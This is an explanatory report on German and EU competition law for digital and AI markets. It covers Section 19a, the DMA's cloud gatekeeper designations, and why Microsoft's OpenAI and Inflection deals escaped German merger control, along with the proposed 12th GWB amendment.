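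| New practices | Reachable if they fit a listed type of conduct | Reachable if they fall under a fixed duty |
| Cloud | Covered, but no known conduct case | Amazon and Microsoft under review |
| AI assistants | Covered if one of the five groups owns them | None named in April 2026 |

Mundt thinks the two laws complement each other. When he announced Microsoft's designation, he pointed out that it applied to the whole company, while the DMA covered only Windows and the professional network LinkedIn. If the office software in the example above belonged to Microsoft, Section 19a would therefore cover it, but the DMA would not.

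The DMA can still apply to an AI assistant indirectly. Google's phone operating system, Android, is a core platform service, so Google has to give competitors access to the Android features that its own services use. The EU is ahead of Germany on this point. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this obligation means for companies that compete with Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

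The Commission began investigating two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, on 18 November 2025. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeeper services even though they miss the DMA's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). It considers them the EU's two largest cloud services and thinks high switching costs tie customers to them. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when companies choose a cloud provider, and that much of the new demand for AI stays within the two ecosystems, as TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查* reported.

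*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that a final decision was in draft in early October and that the Commission planned to adopt it in November. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply, so even on that timetable the duties would not apply before about May 2027. The Bundeskartellamt has broader power and has been able to use it against Amazon's cloud conduct since 2022 and Microsoft's since 2024, but the Commission may be the first to impose duties.

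The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz wants the DMA to cover AI applications. It also wants the EU to designate cloud gatekeepers on qualitative criteria, as the European Commission proposes to do with AWS and Azure. It asks the German government to press for DMA proceedings to be completed within the statutory one-year period.

The DMA is not always quick either. Mundt said in the GCR interview that it is meant to be self-enforcing, but the Commission still needs lengthy proceedings against companies that don't comply. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven of these, imposed fines in two and dropped one. In July it fined Google a total of 890 million euros in two decisions, according to iBusiness' *890 Millionen Euro* (2026). Traditional abuse cases can take even longer. The Commission decided its case about Google's Android contracts in 2018, and the Court of Justice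 upheld a fine of about 4.1 billion euros in its final judgment in July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

### Does Germany need its own rule?

All five groups designated under Section 19a are also gatekeepers under the DMA, so one objection is that the section duplicates EU law. The government replies that the DMA expressly leaves room for national competition law, and that the Bundeskartellamt could pursue much of the same conduct under its ordinary rules, but more slowly. It also cites the Google data case, in which the Bundeskartellamt worked with the Commission and extended a DMA duty to services the DMA did not cover.

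In the car and maps cases, the Bundeskartellamt justified some of the commitments as further obligations beyond the DMA. That is hard to reconcile with the government's insistence that Section 19a is a different kind of law and does not go beyond the DMA. The case for a separate German rule is strongest where the DMA has gaps. One of the largest, in cloud computing, will shrink if the Commission designates AWS and Azure under the DMA.

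### Companies outside the rule

Section 19a does not currently bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia, because the Bundeskartellamt has not designated them. Microsoft's designation covers its subsidiaries, but in 2023 the authority did not consider OpenAI to be affiliated with Microsoft.

The authority could designate more companies under Section 19a. OpenAI might be a candidate if ChatGPT keeps turning into a platform for other businesses, but the authority would have to show that the company has significance across markets, and a popular chatbot alone wouldn't be enough. Ordinary abuse control already applies to any dominant company, including a chip supplier, but it is slower than Section 19a and doesn't help against a company that is growing quickly but isn't yet dominant.

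A sector inquiry into AI and cloud, which Foxglove and 13 other groups have requested, would avoid the problem because it can cover every company in a market. The authority had not opened one by September 2026, according to *The Bundeskartellamt must finally make use of its new powers to intervene* (Bank, 2026). Bank, who writes for the campaign group Rebalance Now, counts six inquiries completed since the authority gained its new powers in 2023, of which only two, on waste management and wholesale fuel, led to follow-up proceedings.

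The fuel case suggests that quick results in AI are unlikely. Companies objected in July 2025 to orders to hand over information, and the dispute in the Düsseldorf court has largely stalled the investigation. In March 2026 parliament strengthened the authority's powers to act after sector inquiries, but Mundt had already told GCR that using them takes many staff and gives companies two chances to go to court. An inquiry into AI would also compete for staff with the Section 19a cases.

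### Breaking up Google

Mundt has suggested that selling parts of Google, such as its online advertising business, might help competition. In the same interview, he welcomed the US Department of Justice's proposal to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He compared Chrome to "the spider in the web" because Google can use it to steer people to its other products.

Mundt does not want the Bundeskartellamt itself to try to break up a company as strong as Google. He thinks that would take a large authority such as the European Commission, with the support of the member states. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to order Google to sell Chrome, finding that Google had not used the browser to carry out its illegal restraints.

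## Why did Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection escape German merger control?

Both deals escaped German merger control because the law required the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and neither OpenAI nor Inflection had them at the decisive time. The Bundeskartellamt did accept that each deal was a merger. A government bill would relax the requirement for substantial operations. With that change, merger control would probably have applied to the Inflection deal, but perhaps not to the OpenAI one.

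### What the authority can review

The authority has to answer two questions. Is the deal a merger? If so, does it meet one of the thresholds for review?

German law defines mergers more broadly than EU law, which requires one company to gain control of another. In Germany, gaining "material competitive influence" is enough, which usually means acquiring a stake of less than 25 percent combined with additional rights. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025* describes three recent cases. A stake of about 6.5 percent was enough to give the German Football League such influence over the sports streaming service Dyn. The energy company E.ON gained influence over the software company PSI without buying any shares, because it was PSI's largest customer and could shape the development of its power grid software. But when the investor TPG bought a minority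 stake in the metering company Techem, the German competition authority found too few additional rights to treat the purchase as a merger.

An AI developer that relies on one investor for money and servers can easily come under this kind of influence.

German merger control usually applies only if the companies together have sales of more than 500 million euros worldwide, one of them has more than 50 million in Germany, and another has more than 17.5 million in Germany. A young AI company may miss the last figure even if a buyer values it at billions. Since 2017, a transaction value threshold has therefore also covered deals that miss only the 17.5 million figure, provided the deal is worth more than 400 million euros and the target has substantial operations in Germany.

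Those operations need not involve sales. Users or research in Germany can also count. In 2025 the authority reviewed two takeovers of companies that had no approved drug, BioNTech's of CureVac and Novo Nordisk's of Akero, and cleared both.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested one billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and gained access to its technology. The companies deepened their partnership in 2021, and Microsoft invested several billion more in January 2023. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's material competitive influence over OpenAI to 2019, or to 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI's German business became substantial only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

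| Date | Event | New merger? | Substantial German business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft invests one billion dollars | Probably | No |
| 2021 | The partnership deepens | Yes, if not already in 2019 | No |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests several billion dollars | No | Yes |

The authority could still have reviewed the 2023 investment if that investment had strengthened the existing link between the companies, since German law can treat this as a new merger. It concluded that the link had not deepened in a way that mattered for competition. This is the most debatable part of the decision, because the investment was huge and the companies had also developed their contracts further. But investing more money doesn't necessarily bring more influence, especially for an investor that was already very influential.

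The result is a little perverse, because Microsoft benefited from gaining its influence early. If the authority had found that the influence began in January 2023, it might well have been able to review the deal.

The authority decided the matter in September 2023, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), and announced the outcome that November. Mundt said officials needed to watch closely how involved the major players became in young AI companies. He also promised to look at OpenAI again if Microsoft's influence grew. Such a review would require that increase in influence, but OpenAI's German business would no longer be an obstacle.

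The ban on anticompetitive agreements still applied to cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI because the authority did not treat them as one group. The authority can use that ban to stop particular agreements, but not to examine in advance whether Microsoft should have such a large role in OpenAI.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar result. It asked for comments on the partnership in December 2023 but did not open a formal inquiry until 4 March 2025. The next day it decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The CMA also thought that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but it did not find that this had since grown into control. Both authorities struggled with a partnership that had developed in stages. Neither assessed its effect on competition,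 so their decisions do not mean that the partnership is harmless.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, founded in 2022, developed a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees but left the company itself in place, an arrangement known as an acqui-hire.

The European Commission announced in September 2024 that it would not decide on the Inflection deal. Earlier that month, in a case about the biotech companies Illumina and Grail, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that member states could not refer a merger to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves. The Bundeskartellamt then had to decide whether it could review the deal under German law.

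The Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. According to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the authority concluded that hiring Inflection's workforce, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a de facto takeover. The deal was also worth more than 400 million euros. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany for merger control to apply, so the authority closed the case in November 2024.

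Mundt presented the outcome as a partial success because it showed that German merger control could cover acqui-hires. In future cases, a buyer cannot avoid review simply by hiring a company's employees instead of buying its shares. But the authority has not yet had to defend this view in court, because it did not prohibit the Inflection deal.

Counting Pi's users also leaves out much of what Microsoft was buying. Mundt said that acqui-hires are a way to acquire a company's competitive potential by hiring its skilled employees. A team that has built one chatbot can help its new employer build a much more successful one, even if hardly anyone in Germany used the original. The user count shows that the deal had a connection to Germany, but it is a poor measure of how important the deal might become.

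### The Meta/Kustomer ruling

Seven months after the authority closed the Inflection case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted "substantial operations" generously. The ruling concerned Meta's purchase of Kustomer, an American provider of customer service software, for about one billion euros. Kustomer had fewer than ten business customers in Germany and made less than 1 percent of its turnover there, according to an article by the law firm Blomstein for the legal directory Chambers.

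The court nevertheless held that Kustomer's operations in Germany were substantial because its software processed order data about people there, even though the businesses paying for the software were mostly elsewhere. It excluded only marginal operations and held that turnover was generally the wrong measure, as SZA explains.

This might have helped in the Inflection case, because the authority had described Inflection's German operations as "only minor", which does not necessarily mean marginal. But the ruling did not settle whether the authority could count a company's likely future business in Germany. Austria introduced a similar threshold at the same time as Germany, and its Supreme Court had decided in March 2025 that future activities do not count, according to Noerr's *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act* (2026).

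The ruling also increased the burden on companies. Under the broad test, a buyer may have to notify a deal between two foreign companies because of some data about German customers. Chambers reports that the authority suggested the ruling could extend beyond data processing to almost any business connection with Germany.

### Mundt's change of mind on call-in powers

A call-in power lets an authority demand notification of a merger below the normal thresholds. A growing number of EU countries have adopted one, partly in response to the Illumina/Grail judgment.

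In late 2024 Mundt wanted to lower the transaction value threshold from 400 million to 300 million euros, according to Axinn's *Competition Law Developments in Germany*. That would not have made the OpenAI or Inflection deals reviewable, since both were worth more than 400 million euros. But he also wanted the authority to consider AI companies' future operations, which addresses the reason the two deals escaped merger control.

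In January 2025 Mundt told GCR that the authority was "not really looking for call-in powers". He argued that global merger filings could become unmanageable if all 140 members of the International Competition Network had them. He preferred carefully designed thresholds, which would miss some deals but give companies legal certainty.

Within about a year and a half, he changed his mind. Chambers reports that he openly advocated a "modified discretionary call-in power". In an interview with Politico, summarized in osna.fm's *Antitrust Chief Calls for Expanded Powers to Combat Price Fixing*, he said economically significant mergers, especially in digital markets, were escaping merger control. He cited "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a smaller one and absorbs it or shuts it down.

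Mundt's earlier objections still matter. A company that has checked every threshold and found its deal exempt may still have to wait for an official to decide whether to call the deal in. If several countries have this power, the buyer may need to prepare for several reviews, and the seller may prefer a safer-looking offer. A short deadline for calling in deals would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

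The argument for call-in powers is that lawmakers can't anticipate every kind of deal. A lower threshold would subject many harmless mergers to review to catch a few harmful ones, whereas a call-in power lets officials select the cases that worry them. The existing threshold has itself become hard to apply since the Meta/Kustomer ruling, which weakens the objection that call-in powers would reduce legal certainty.

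Germany already has a more limited power of this kind. After a sector inquiry, the authority can require a particular company to notify mergers that fall below the thresholds. It first used this power in November 2025, when it ordered the Rethmann Group, which owns the waste company Remondis, to notify certain acquisitions for three years. The order covers targets with revenue of at least 100,000 euros in the affected areas. The authority would have to conduct a sector inquiry before issuing a similar order for AI, and an order with a minimum revenue might miss start-ups that have not yet sold anything in Germany.

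### The 12th amendment

The German government chose to extend the transaction value threshold instead of creating a general call-in power. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would also cover targets that do not yet have substantial operations in Germany but are expected to. The government names Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection as examples of mergers that the authority could not review.

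According to Noerr, a draft from before 2017 already included future operations, but lawmakers left them out of the final version. The Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, has long argued for a weaker requirement and has suggested dropping it.

For deals that qualify only because of their value, companies could first submit a short notice. They could go ahead unless the Bundeskartellamt asked for a full notification within two weeks. Noerr points out that the government deliberately decided against giving the authority a power to call in deals, although MLex (2026) described the June proposal as doing so. Noerr's reading is the better one, since the duty to notify would still depend on criteria in the law rather than on an official's choice. The notice was compulsory in the ministry's June draft, but the August bill makes it voluntary, as the Bundeskartellamt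 had asked.

The bill would also exempt more mergers from review by raising the turnover thresholds. The worldwide threshold would rise from 500 million to 750 million euros, and the two German thresholds from 50 million to 75 million and from 17.5 million to 20 million.

The government argues that inflation and economic growth push more companies over fixed thresholds each year, and that fewer filings would let officials concentrate on important cases. It expects its changes to merger control to save businesses about 2.8 million euros a year, with 147 fewer preliminary reviews and one fewer in-depth review.

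In June 2026, Mundt objected that the higher thresholds risked "under-enforcement". He had also told GCR that the authority could handle 800 to 900 filings a year quite well, and that its officials knew their markets partly because they saw so many cases.

The economics ministry accepts that the higher thresholds would probably let through one anticompetitive merger a year, according to Heuking's *Overview of the Draft Bill for the 12th GWB Amendment* (2026). The Bundeskartellamt replied that a single such merger could cost customers far more than businesses would save. That is plausible, since in a market with annual sales of 300 million euros, a 1 percent price increase would cost customers about 3 million euros a year if they kept buying the same amount.

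The disputed threshold increases would mainly affect smaller and regional markets, since Microsoft and Google are far above even the higher thresholds. The extension to future operations matters much more for AI deals, though the government expects it to add only about two cases a year.

BDI, the main German industry federation, has the opposite complaint. In *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, it calls the increase in the thresholds too modest and says the extension creates new uncertainties. The Bundeskartellamt wanted to go further and replace the test of substantial operations with one based on a merger's effects in Germany.

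Despite the authority's criticism, the government kept the higher thresholds in its July draft bill, according to SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht* (2026), and sent the bill to the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, on 14 August. The Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht* (2026) reports that the Greens introduced their own motion on the reform in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in early October. Experts were divided at a hearing there later that month, according to Jeglinski's *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (2026). The Bundeskartellamt used the hearing to welcome another part of the bill, which would let it search data on public contracts for signs of bid-rigging.

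No public report of a final vote had appeared by early December. In June, Blomstein expected the law to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The bill would also limit future presidents of the authority to a single eight-year term, less than half of Mundt's time in office.

### Would the bill have caught the AI deals?

The Inflection deal would probably have qualified for review. The government says that forecasts of future business will usually cover up to two years, and it cites as a typical example digital products developed abroad for users around the world. Pi was such a product and already had some German users. Microsoft could have argued that Pi had little future without the people who built it, but the government also treats the removal of a potential competitor as a sign that a merger affects Germany.

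The authority might still have cleared the deal after a review. To block it, the authority would have had to show that the deal threatened to impede competition significantly, which would have been difficult because the chatbot was small and had several stronger competitors.

The government uses OpenAI to justify the bill, but it is a harder case. If Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, OpenAI's substantial German business was about four years away. Forecasts may look three to five years ahead only in exceptional cases and for clear reasons, and a merely conceivable market entry isn't enough. In 2019 OpenAI was a research company without a mass-market product.

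If Microsoft's influence over OpenAI began in 2021, a two-year forecast would barely have reached 2023, but the authority would have had to predict OpenAI's German business before ChatGPT existed. A call-in power would have removed the need to meet a fixed threshold, but officials would still have had to recognize in 2019 or 2021 that OpenAI was worth investigating.
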